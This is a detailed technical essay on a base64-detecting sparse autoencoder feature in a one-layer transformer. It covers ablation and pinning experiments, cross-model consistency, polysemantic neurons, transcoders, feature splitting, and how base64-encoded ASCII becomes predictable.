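The measurement is the change in the log-probability of each actual next token. If a model gives the correct base64 fragment a probability of 2% with the feature and 0.5% without it, ablation lowers the log-probability by ln 4, or about 1.4, which means the feature was helping with that prediction. Because the calculation includes the other features and the real layer normalisation, it tests for all three possible problems with logit weights, but only on the passages someone examines.

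Pinning does the reverse by holding the feature at a high value, whatever the text, while the model generates. For the Arabic feature, the team prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue in an expected way. When they set the feature to the highest value they had observed, the model produced Arabic text.

The paper explains ablation and pinning in detail only for Arabic, but both have also been applied to base64. The paper's online feature browser includes ablation results for every feature in A/1, and the team names base64 among the features whose removal lowers the appropriate probabilities, but doesn't give an average effect for it. On pinning, Bricken's thesis *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), which includes a version of the study, states that activating the base64 feature makes the model generate base64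 text.

Ablation seems to me the more informative of the two here.

In a one-layer model, pinning the feature at its maximum mostly confirms what we could predict from the logit weights, since a large enough push towards base64 tokens will produce base64 tokens. It also activates the feature in a passage where it would normally be inactive. Ablation removes a naturally occurring activation, which shows whether the model's output depended on it.

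In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) combined logit weights and ablation in two much larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that the passages on which a feature fires provide only correlational evidence about its role. They used the weights to find features that promote a coherent group of tokens, then ablated each one and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across tests, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size.

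One criterion in their method is that a feature's ten most promoted tokens should have similar spellings, such as "http" and "https". Base64 fragments like zf, mF and Gp have almost nothing in common in spelling, so a base64 feature would probably fail this criterion even if its effect on the model were clear.

### A feature that keeps itself active

When the model generates text, the base64 feature can keep itself active from one token to the next. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with the single base64 feature in their smallest dictionary, A/0:

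1. The feature fires on a base64 token.
2. It raises the scores of fragments such as Qg and zA.
3. The model samples one of these fragments and adds it to the text.
4. The new token, together with the base64 before it, activates the feature again.

"Towards Monosemanticity" compares this loop to a finite state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. The base64 loop has one state, which leads back to itself. Other loops have more states. For example, two features alternate to produce variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one firing on the words in capitals and the other on the underscores.

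Each step of the loop connects to the next through the generated text, so the loop isn't a circuit in the usual sense. During training, the model learned that base64 usually follows base64, but the next token always came from a real document, whatever the model had predicted. The loop appears only once the model's own predictions become its input.

The loop could also end on its own. If each token had a 95% chance of leading to another base64 token, a string would last 20 tokens on average. Pinning the feature doesn't test this, because it keeps the activation high whatever token the model produces. A better test would be to activate the feature for one token, stop intervening, and count how many base64 tokens follow.

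### The same feature in other models

To check whether the base64 feature was an accident of one training run, Bricken and colleagues looked for it in transformer B, which differs from A only in its random starting weights. They trained a dictionary of the same size on B's activations and searched for the feature whose activations correlated best with those of A/1/2357 over about 41 million tokens.

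The base64 feature's best match in B/1 is B/1/2165, with a correlation of 0.85. This feature is also highly specific to base64, and its logit weights have a similar second group of base64 tokens. The median feature in A/1 has a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in B/1, while the median for neurons is 0.46. The base64 feature therefore has a closer match than most, though the Arabic, DNA and Hebrew features all have correlations above 0.9. The base64 correlation may be lower than theirs because the two dictionaries divide base64 among their features in slightly different ways.

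The SoLU model also has a base64 neuron, although it uses a different activation function and a somewhat different dataset. The SoLU models also had neurons for hexadecimal and for text in capitals, and the ReLU model has features for both. These similarities make it less likely that base64 units result from one particular architecture or from the autoencoder, since researchers found the SoLU neuron without an autoencoder. But the comparison is based on how the units look, and Bricken and colleagues don't report a correlation between them.

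Dictionaries in general are less consistent than the base64 feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the type Bricken and colleagues used, were more stable than a newer type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's activations but not a complete, universal list of the features the model uses.

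In a January 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team also left open whether features are real parts of a model or "just a pragmatically useful abstraction". A unit that appears in every run is a better candidate for a real part than one that appears in 30% of them, but the feature could be so consistent because all these models learned from text that contains base64.

### Does the feature belong to the model or the data?

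An autoencoder learns from a model's activations, which depend on both the model and its input text. Base64 strings differ so much from other text that their activations might differ somewhat even in an untrained network. The autoencoder could therefore find a base64 feature that had no role in the model's predictions.

Bricken and colleagues' main reply is that the feature has sensible effects on the model's output, which was not used in training the autoencoder. The model must therefore be the reason the direction promotes base64 tokens.

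The output effects are a good argument that the model uses this direction, but they can't establish which of several similar directions, if any, is the model's own unit. Subtracting the MLP's average activations on other text from its average activations on base64 text would also give a direction, without any autoencoder. In a trained model, that direction would probably promote base64 tokens too.

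As a control, the team randomly shuffled the entries within each of transformer A's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned but preserves the overall distribution of weights. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts like computer code, and the team couldn't interpret these in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens does alone.

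The description of the control doesn't mention base64, but A/1/2357 looks unlike either kind of feature. It fires on many different fragments that have little in common except that they occur in base64. In the shuffled model, the vectors for zf and mF are unrelated, so there is no obvious reason for one direction to cover both. A direct test would be to correlate the base64 score with every feature from the shuffled model and compare the highest correlation with 0.38.

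The team also used a language model to judge features from the trained model and the shuffled control. They gave Claude examples of where a feature fires, asked it to explain the feature, and had it use that explanation to predict activations on new text. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score because more of them fire on a single token, and an explanation like "fires on the word file" is easy to write and apply. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher. A human judge also preferred the trained model's features, partly because the human scoring took account of logit weights, which are meaningless after shuffling.

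In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and in another they kept the learned token vectors and randomised the rest. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the explanation to judge which tokens activated the feature.

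In many settings, the features of trained and random models received similar scores, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a further control, the team replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that consistent token vectors are enough to produce features that a language model can explain, even without training.

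Heap and colleagues write that automated scores separated trained from random models well in Bricken and colleagues' study. That is hard to reconcile with the shuffled model's higher median score. The two studies agree more than this description implies, since both found that a random model can do well on automated scores because its features are simple.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract properties. In random models, the spread tended to be low and did not increase in this way, because the features continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

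These results seriously weaken the use of a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. They weaken the case for A/1/2357 much less, because that case relies on the feature's response to many different base64 tokens and on its effects on the output. A random model could still contain a feature that correlates with base64, but there would be no reason to expect the model to predict more base64 when that feature fired.

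## Neurons that mix encoded text with other text in ReLU and GELU models

Bricken and colleagues checked whether the base64 feature A/1/2357 was just a copy of one of the model's neurons. Over about 40 million tokens, the neuron whose activations best matched the feature's was A/neurons/470, with a correlation of only 0.18.

### The neuron closest to the base64 feature

A/neurons/470 responds noticeably to base64, but it also fires on code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses and other things. Its logit weights raise the scores of base64 tokens somewhat, but they raise the scores of some other tokens, such as filename endings, much more. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the neuron helps represent base64 but largely does other things.

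The correlation of 0.18 means that the neuron's activation accounts for about 3% of the variation in the feature's activation, since 0.18 squared is about 0.03. If we treat both as either on or off, 0.03 is also roughly the neuron's specificity (the share of its firings that coincide with the feature) times its sensitivity (the share of the feature's firings that coincide with the neuron). A neuron that fired every time the feature did would have this correlation if the feature were off for about 97% of the neuron's firings.

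A layer can have a clean base64 direction even when the neuron closest to that direction also fires on other text. For example, suppose neuron P fires on base64 and code, neuron Q fires on base64 and Korean, and a third unit computes ReLU(P + Q − 1).

| Text | P | Q | ReLU(P + Q − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| base64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| code | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third unit fires only on base64, though neither neuron does. If base64 made up 0.1% of tokens and code 3% (invented frequencies), P would have a correlation of about 0.18 with base64, despite firing on every base64 token. A neuron can therefore reliably help to detect base64 even if its correlation with base64 is low.

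Real features can involve many more neurons. Bricken and colleagues report that their Arabic feature, expressed as a unit vector, has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons. The three largest in magnitude are negative, so the feature consists partly of lower activity in some neurons.

The other features they examined closely are even harder to find among the neurons. The neuron closest to both the Arabic and the Hebrew feature is A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The neuron closest to the DNA feature is A/neurons/67, but DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of the text that activates it. They also tried picking the neuron with the largest coefficient in a feature's direction, but this sometimes missed a similar neuron that they found by correlation, perhaps because neurons differ in the scale of their activations.

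The logit weights of A/neurons/470 suggest that it is polysemantic, even though base64, code, HTML and web addresses could all be grouped as text written for machines. The neuron promotes filename endings, which are sensible predictions near the end of a web address but poor ones in the middle of an encoded image. If it represented machine-readable text in general, one would expect it to promote tokens that suit all its contexts about equally. The neuron that mixes academic citations with Korean is a clearer case, because its contexts have no similar category in common.

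The mixture is also a little surprising under the superposition hypothesis. Contexts that never occur together interfere least when they share a neuron, which is how Bricken and colleagues explain the neuron that mixes languages. But base64 often appears inside HTML and web addresses, so the attention block may pick up evidence of both at the same token. Perhaps the neuron responds to evidence that these contexts share, and other neurons distinguish between them.

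### Scoring neurons against features

A/neurons/470 is one neuron, chosen because it resembles a feature. To compare neurons and features more generally, Bricken and colleagues had one author score a sample of both without knowing which was which.

They divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each, because they thought earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples. The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features, based on his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the logit weights. He considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

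They also asked Claude to explain each unit from its activations and then use the explanation to pick out tokens that the unit promotes. Claude averaged 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The SoLU study's judges found about 35% of the neurons in ordinary models interpretable. This conflicts less with the median of 0 than it seems to, because the two studies used different models and different evidence. The judges in 2022 saw only text on which a neuron fired strongly, while the annotator in 2023 saw text from the neuron's whole range of activation, so a neuron can easily seem interpretable to the judges but not to the annotator.

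### Why training might favour a shared neuron

Superposition can explain why A/neurons/470 responds to several kinds of text, but training can favour a shared neuron even without superposition, as the toy model of one on-or-off neuron and four equally common contexts showed. In that model, a neuron for one context reduces the loss from ln 4 (about 1.39) to ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82), while a neuron shared by two contexts reduces it to ln 2 (about 0.69).

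The difference comes from how much information an on-or-off signal can carry. If a neuron fires on a fraction p of tokens, knowing whether it fired can reduce the average loss by at most

```
−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)
```

which is largest when p is one half.

| Share of tokens on which the neuron fires | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.56 |
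| 50% | 0.69 |

A neuron that fired only on a context that makes up one token in a thousand could save at most 0.008, however well it detected that context. If base64 is about that rare, giving it its own neuron looks wasteful, and having the neuron also fire on code and web addresses would raise that limit considerably.

This argument is weaker for a real layer than the table suggests. A ReLU neuron's activation varies in strength, so it can carry more information than an on-or-off signal. A real layer also has hundreds of neurons, and each one's value depends on what the others already contribute. The one-layer SoLU model seems to have a base64 neuron anyway.

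The incentive also depends on the loss function. Language models are trained on the log-probability of the correct token, which produces the losses above. If we instead score the toy model by the squared error of its predicted probabilities, the two neurons tie, each with an average error of ½. Bricken and colleagues make this point more generally. It matters for their method because sparse autoencoders are trained on squared error, so they lack the same incentive to merge contexts.

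If base64 and code shared a neuron without superposition, and only one neuron could fire at a time, the layer's activations for the two could differ only in size, so no autoencoder could find a direction for base64 alone. In the ReLU model, however, the feature A/1/2357 separates base64 from code, so other neurons must carry information that A/neurons/470 lacks. Superposition is therefore the more natural explanation for this neuron, though the toy model may help explain why training didn't remove the mixing.

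### Looking for encoded text in GELU models

Researchers have studied this mixing less in GELU models. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda built Neuroscope, a website that shows the 20 passages that most activate each neuron in a range of small models, including GELU models and GPT-2. He has suggested that newcomers look for base64 and hexadecimal neurons in these models. He also recommends checking whether a candidate base64 neuron promotes base64 tokens.

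These are suggestions without results to support them. No one appears to have documented a base64 neuron in a GELU model with evidence beyond its top examples, which can easily mislead. A catalogue entry full of base64 would show that a neuron responds strongly to base64, but not what else it does. A/neurons/470 might seem to respond almost exclusively to base64 in such a catalogue if base64 activated it more strongly than code does.

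Nanda's one-layer GELU and SoLU models would allow a good comparison because he trained them from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. Someone could run the base64 score from the previous section on both to see which has the better base64 neuron. They would have to decide what counts as firing, since GELU's output can be negative and a more negative output doesn't always mean a worse match. For example, an input of −1 gives a lower output than an input of −2.

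*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) provides better evidence about how features in the GELU model relate to its neurons. Nanda trained sparse autoencoders on this one-layer model, which has 2,048 neurons and was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, eight per neuron as in A/1, and was trained on 2 billion tokens. The reconstruction preserved 92% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, compared with 79% for A/1.

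Nanda then measured how concentrated each feature's direction was. He squared the direction's coefficients and calculated what share of the total belonged to the largest neuron and to the next nine:

- About 4% of features were well explained by one neuron. It had more than 35% of the total, and the next nine had less than 10%.
- Another 4% or so were well explained by two to ten neurons.
- The remaining 92% were spread out, with less than 35% of the total in their top ten neurons.

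The 35% threshold is generous, because a direction that just passes it has a cosine similarity of only 0.59 with the neuron (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Even by this standard, very few features were close to a single neuron. This surprised Nanda, who had expected autoencoders to favour small groups of neurons because few neurons are strongly active at once.

In the GELU model, the coefficients of almost all the features were more uneven than those of a randomly generated direction, with a few neurons mattering much more than the rest. The features therefore partly align with individual neurons, as expected in a layer with a privileged basis, but most of them use many neurons.

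There are several reasons to be cautious about the 92%. Nanda couldn't rule out that the true features involve fewer neurons and that the autoencoder added noise to them. A bug in his training code also allowed the directions to drift from length 1. Finally, much of a direction may have no effect on the model, because the 2,048 neurons feed into a vector of only 512 numbers, which loses at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space. The proportion is the same in transformer A, where 512 neurons feed into 128 numbers. An autoencoder trained on the activations still represents the lost dimensions, which could make a feature look more spread out than the part of it the model uses.

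None of the case studies involves encoded text. Of the first eight features Nanda inspected after excluding the very rare ones, six seemed interpretable. They included one for phrases like "and I", one for the word "though", and one for headlines, which a single neuron dominated. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the figures above exclude these. During training, Nanda also reset features that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. If encoded text such as base64 is very rare in this model's data, a feature for it could have been excluded or reset.

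### Context neurons in GPT-2 small

Several studies since 2025 have found neurons more useful than the evidence described so far suggests. That evidence makes neurons in ordinary models look like poor units for studying encoded text.

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) searched the first layer of GPT-2 small, a GELU model, for neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding text. The aim was to find them from the model's weights, without first collecting activations over a large body of text.

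Attention makes it impossible to know in advance how much one token will contribute. An attention head takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, and each weight is the token's score divided by the sum of all the scores, which depends on the whole text. But some heads spread their attention widely, and their scores depend little on which tokens they attend to. For these heads the sum stays fairly stable, so Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text" and treated it as a constant.

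With the sum fixed, the combined output of six such heads is approximately a weighted total of one contribution per token. We can then list which tokens in the vocabulary push any given neuron up or down. Gibson kept the neurons with at least 20 strongly contributing tokens, using a threshold that selected at least 100 neurons.

Neuron 704, for example, appears to separate Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "colour", "centre", "Labour" and "BBC" push it up, while "color", "center", "Texas" and "baseball" push it down. It hadn't fired on the calibration text. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing and code. Over 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the approximation and the heads' true contribution to a neuron was 0.95.

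The code neuron is the closest of these examples to encoded text. The method should still suit base64, because a base64 neuron's list would be unmistakable, with fragments like zf, mF and Gp at the top. A neuron like A/neurons/470 would presumably have such fragments mixed with HTML labels and pieces of code. The list comes from the weights, so it wouldn't depend on which passages were in a dataset.

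The approximation might be poor on encoded text. The sum is least stable where common words such as "the" are unusually rare or frequent, and base64 has no common words. Some heads also behave differently on programming text. Gibson suggests choosing a calibration text from the domain of interest, which would probably help. The analysis also assumes that the current token is "the". This isolates the effect of context, but a base64 neuron may also require a fragment at the current position.

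The study shows that individual neurons in an ordinary GELU model can track recognisable contexts. It doesn't rule out that they also track other contexts, because the lists cover only six attention heads and leave out the neurons' other inputs.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of units and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually build circuits from dictionary features because they assume neurons are too messy. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly 459,000 neurons, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

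Their main task was subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 to test it. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. They also removed the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

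They chose the neurons by estimating each one's influence with a method called RelP, which temporarily treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers so that influence passes backwards through the layers in proportion. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, which is comparable to circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage, some by using the MLP's output instead of its hidden layer. The output is a sum over all the neurons and has no privileged basis, and circuits built from its coordinates were about 100 times as large as those built from the hidden layer.

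They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made it name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting just one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

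None of the tasks in the study's main case involves encoded text, which limits the evidence it provides about a neuron like A/neurons/470. A circuit for subject-verb agreement has to work on sentences about parents, athletes and managers. One of its neurons could also fire on base64 and still belong in the circuit, but the test would not detect the base64 response.

### Neurons with two ends

Llama and most other recent models have gated MLPs, which complicate the idea of what a neuron responds to. A ReLU or GELU neuron compares its input with one pattern of weights. A gated neuron has two patterns, so it computes two dot products, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through an activation function:

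```
h = φ(g) · u
```

In Llama, φ(g) is g times sigmoid(g), which is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. With g = 3, the activation is about 8.6 when u = 3 and about −8.6 when u = −3. The neuron can therefore have large positive or large negative activations, and completely different text may cause each.

When φ(g) is close to g, the activation is roughly g times u, which one can rewrite as

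```
g · u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]
```

The first square dominates when u is positive and the second when u is negative. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore treat each gated neuron as two units. The positive unit responds to the sum of the two weight patterns and the negative unit to their difference. These directions are nearly at right angles, so there is little reason to expect the two units to have related meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski then keep only the 50 or so strongest activations in a layer, which turns a continuous signal into units that are either on or off. Arora and colleagues also give each neuron's sign when they describe what it does.

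RelP needs an adjustment for gated neurons too. If g is 3 and u is 2, the usual calculation credits each with their full product of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the credit gives each 3, so the total equals the product.

In a gated model, a list of a neuron's highest activations leaves out its negative ones. A neuron could activate positively on base64 and negatively on recipes. Anyone searching for base64 neurons would have to examine both kinds of activation and decide whether a neuron counts as monosemantic if only one kind is specific to base64.

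### Dictionary features that are neurons

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features are meant to reproduce what the layer computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that many of the features were nearly copies of neurons.

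They called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary at 1 billion parameters and 37.1% at 27 billion. Because they fired more than ten times as often as other features, they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all activations, respectively. The growth with model size is partly because larger models have more neurons to match, while the dictionaries stayed the same size.

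The lower threshold, 0.6, is almost the same as Nanda's 35%, since 0.6 squared is 0.36. His 4% is in the same range as the smallest of these figures, though he compared directions among the neurons and they compared input and output weights. Their result also depends heavily on depth. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the activations in the early layers and over half from the middle of the model onwards. A one-layer model's only MLP must do the work of both early and late layers, so it isn't obvious which it should resemble.

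Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested which features reflect the layer's real computation by comparing how the transcoder's output and the MLP's output respond to small changes in the input. The agreement was about 0.3 for the full transcoder, where 1 is perfect. It was also about 0.3 for neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together. They then trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In most of their settings, most of the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron features.

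The study's detailed examples cover line breaks, arithmetic and the colour red, not encoded text, but another of its tests is relevant. The team looked for the feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons had a mean score of 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure. But in the passage that most activated each unit, the feature was firing on the right phrase 75.6% of the time and the neuron almost never.

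Base64 could produce the same discrepancy because it is rare. A neuron that fires on 95% of base64 tokens and 5% of other tokens would look like an excellent base64 detector on a test set with equal amounts of both. But if base64 makes up 0.1% of ordinary text, less than 2% of the neuron's firings there would be on base64.

### Busy neurons that still do useful work

The newer studies conflict less with the case of A/neurons/470 than they first appear to. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at the strongest activations, but that the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores when the researchers sampled from the full range. The SoLU judges in 2022 and the ReLU annotator in 2023 differed in a similar way. Even neuron features, which closely match a neuron's weights, fire only about a third as often as the neuron.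 They seem to capture its main function but leave out much of its other activity.

A neuron's activity on other kinds of text often doesn't matter to someone tracing a circuit, because the strongest activations have the largest effects and the prompt usually determines which of the neuron's meanings applies. If a web address is about to end in .png, it makes little difference that a neuron promoting filename endings would also have fired on a cryptographic key. But this other activity matters a great deal to someone using a neuron to detect base64, because most of the detections would be false positives.

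Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a case in Gemma 3 4B that closely resembles A/neurons/470. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", layer 22 has no neuron dedicated to the colour, and three polysemantic neurons fire together instead. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. When such a feature is active, the activations of its neurons form a cluster clearly separate from their activations on other text. The neurons are real parts of the computation, but their combination is easier to interpret than any one of them.

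They are unsure how much such combined features belong to the model, partly because so few of them reappear when training is repeated. By contrast, the base64 feature A/1/2357 has a close match in a second transformer with different starting weights, even though it barely correlates with any single neuron. Finding a match in another transformer is a harder test than retraining a dictionary on the same model, but this result comes from a one-layer model and a different kind of dictionary. In some of their own dictionaries, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a substantial number of stable features that weren't neurons, but they didn't investigate what those features represent.

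## How one base64 feature became three, then many

The base64 feature A/1/2357 skips single digits, but the smallest dictionary for the same transformer has a base64 feature without these gaps. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found that the larger ones divide base64 among more features:

| Dictionary | Features in total | Features specific to base64 |
|---|---|---|
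| A/0 | 512 | 1 |
| A/1 | 4,096 | 3 |
| A/2 | 16,384 | "many more" |

*Towards Monosemanticity* calls this feature splitting. Each dictionary is trained separately, so a feature doesn't literally divide as its dictionary grows. A/0/45, the one base64 feature in A/0, became three only in the sense that three features in A/1 together seem to fire wherever A/0/45 does.

A/1 has eight times as many features as A/0 but only three times as many for base64, so base64 has a smaller share of the larger dictionary. A/0 already has a hexadecimal feature, A/0/119, so the split isn't a matter of separating base64 from hexadecimal.

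### From one feature to three

The feature A/0/45 seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. A co-author of the paper, posting as thebasepoint (2023), wrote that the feature makes the model predict "little random tokens" such as zc, Ct and ZY.

A dictionary feature always pushes the model towards the same tokens, and its activation only sets how hard. A/0/45 therefore can't represent the fact that different tokens should follow a letter and a digit, or that encoded text continues differently from an encoded image. A/1 has room for some of these differences:

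| Feature | Fires mostly on | Next tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A/1/2357 | letters in base64 | base64 fragments |
| A/1/2364 | digits in base64 | largely the same fragments, but digits much less |
| A/1/1544 | base64 that encodes plain text | base64 fragments |

The three base64 features can overlap. A/1/2357 and A/1/2364 differ in which current tokens they respond to, while A/1/1544 depends on what kind of data the string contains. According to thebasepoint, A/1/2357 fires on all base64 except single digits, so it would fire on most tokens of encoded text. If a string contains the kind of data A/1/1544 responds to, a letter token in it could therefore activate both features. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

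### Why digits have their own feature

A/1/2364 reflects the tokenizer's habit of joining neighbouring digits, which makes a lone digit evidence that no other digit comes next.

It is easy to estimate how much this helps with prediction. Suppose that the string is random, so each of the 64 characters is equally likely, and that the vocabulary contains every pair of digits, so two neighbouring digits always merge. A lone digit then rules out ten characters for the next position:

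```
without the clue:   each of 64 characters has probability 1/64
with the clue:      each of 54 characters has probability 1/54
gain:               ln(64/54) ≈ 0.17 nats
```

A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural. The loss from predicting a random base64 character is ln 64, or about 4.16 nats, so the clue reduces the loss by about 4%, and only for a character directly after a lone digit.

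Even if every pair of digits merges, runs of three or more digits reduce this gain. If 78 comes before 89 in the tokenizer's order of joins, the tokenizer splits 789 into 78 and 9. If 89 comes first, it splits 789 into 7 and 89, so a digit follows a lone 7. In random base64, with no digit tokens longer than two, this happens after a little over 1% of lone digits. A random character is a digit about 16% of the time, so a lone digit is still good evidence that the next character isn't a digit, but the gain falls to about 0.12 nats.

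This exception may also explain a detail in the logit weights. thebasepoint reports that the weights of the letter and digit features are highly correlated except on ten digit tokens, which the digit feature suppresses. These are presumably the single-digit tokens 0 to 9, the only tokens a lone digit rules out completely. If the feature also suppressed the two-digit tokens, there should be about 110 exceptions.

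Letters give similar clues. A token t is less likely to come before a token h if the tokenizer would have joined them into th. But each letter joins with its own set of tokens, while all ten digits rule out the same ten tokens, so a single feature can serve for all the digits.

The MLP's involvement is harder to explain. A lone digit can't be followed by another lone digit in any text, not just in base64, so the model could learn the rule from the current token without detecting the context. One possible reason is that the model generally responds to base64 by promoting base64 tokens, including digits. After a lone digit, this would raise the scores of tokens that can't occur, and some other part of the model would have to lower them. A separate response for digits would avoid that correction.

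On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bricken recalled the digit feature as predicting more digits. This was probably a slip, because the published logit weights show the opposite and the explanation based on the tokenizer depends on those weights.

The Arabic feature has similar gaps. It fails to fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") in exactly the places where another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fires. Bricken and colleagues often found that a second feature covered the cases the main one missed.

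### How the team deciphered the third feature

A/1/1544 was harder to understand because it fired on some base64 strings and not others, with no obvious rule in the characters.

The clue was that the feature responds particularly strongly to ICAgICAg, the token that encodes six spaces. thebasepoint credits Brian Chen, another of the paper's authors, with noticing that the feature fired strongly on ICAg.

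Long runs of spaces are common in indented code and rare in images and cryptographic keys, so ICAg is a good sign that the encoded data is text. It is also easier to recognise than an encoded word, because a long run of spaces produces it wherever the run begins.

Chen then ran the examples on which the feature fired through a base64 decoder. According to thebasepoint, every one decoded cleanly into plain text, usually code. The paper reports, a little more cautiously, that the examples that most activate A/1/1544 contain stretches that decode to ASCII, the standard encoding for English letters, digits and punctuation. None of the top examples for the other two features do.

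### Decoding a fragment

These examples are tricky to decode. A decoder reads base64 in groups of four characters and has to start at the beginning of a group, but the team's feature browser shows a token with four tokens on either side, so a snippet can begin anywhere within a group.

As an example of what goes wrong, the table shows the result of decoding four characters from each possible starting point in ICAgICAg, the encoding of a run of spaces.

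| Characters decoded | Each of the three bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ICAg | 00100000 | a space |
| CAgI | 00001000 | the backspace control code |
| AgIC | 00000010 | another control code |
| gICA | 10000000 | not ASCII |

Decoding produces printable text only from the correct starting point, so Bricken and colleagues selected the substring of each example that decoded to the most printable ASCII characters.

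This method is sensible, but choosing the best substring makes accidental matches more likely. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so three random bytes are all printable about 5% of the time. A snippet of 16 random base64 characters contains 13 stretches of four characters, and the chance that at least one decodes to three printable characters is about 50%, so a match that short means very little. The probability that all 16 characters decode to 12 printable ones by chance is only about 7 in a million.

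The strength of the evidence depends on how long the decoded stretches were. If very short matches had counted, some of the other two features' examples should have passed as well, and none did.

### Why encoded text is easier to predict

A model might gain from recognising encoded ASCII because ASCII leaves a pattern in base64. ASCII has only 128 characters, so it needs seven of a byte's eight bits, and the first bit is always 0. Every three bytes of ASCII text therefore contain three bits whose values are known in advance. Writing these as 0 and the other bits as x shows where they end up:

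```
three bytes       0xxxxxxx   0xxxxxxx   0xxxxxxx
six-bit groups    0xxxxx   xx0xxx   xxxx0x   xxxxxx
```

Three of the four characters have one fixed bit, which halves the possible characters at each of those positions. The first character of each group must have a value from 0 to 31, so it is A–Z or a–f. The second can only be A–H, Q–X, g–n, w–z or 0–3. The third also has 32 possibilities, scattered through the alphabet, and the fourth can be any of the 64.

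Halving the possibilities saves ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at three positions out of four, for an average of 0.52 nats per character. This is three times the best possible gain from the digit clue, and it applies throughout the string.

To get all of this gain, however, the model must track its position within the group. Base64 tokens differ in length, so it would have to count characters from the start of the string, which is difficult for one attention block. A model that detected only that the data was ASCII would have to average over the four positions. For otherwise random ASCII bytes, its gain would be about 0.10 nats per character, a fifth of the full amount.

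Some tokens do reveal the position. ICAgICAg decodes to sensible text only if it starts at the beginning of a group, so the character after it also starts a new group.

Real text is also far from random, so its base64 encoding is more predictable than the fixed bits alone would make it. If the first byte of a group is a lowercase letter, the group's first character is Y, Z, a, b, c, d or e. If that byte is a space, the first character is I. A model can learn that such characters and their usual neighbours are common in some base64 strings without representing bits or bytes.

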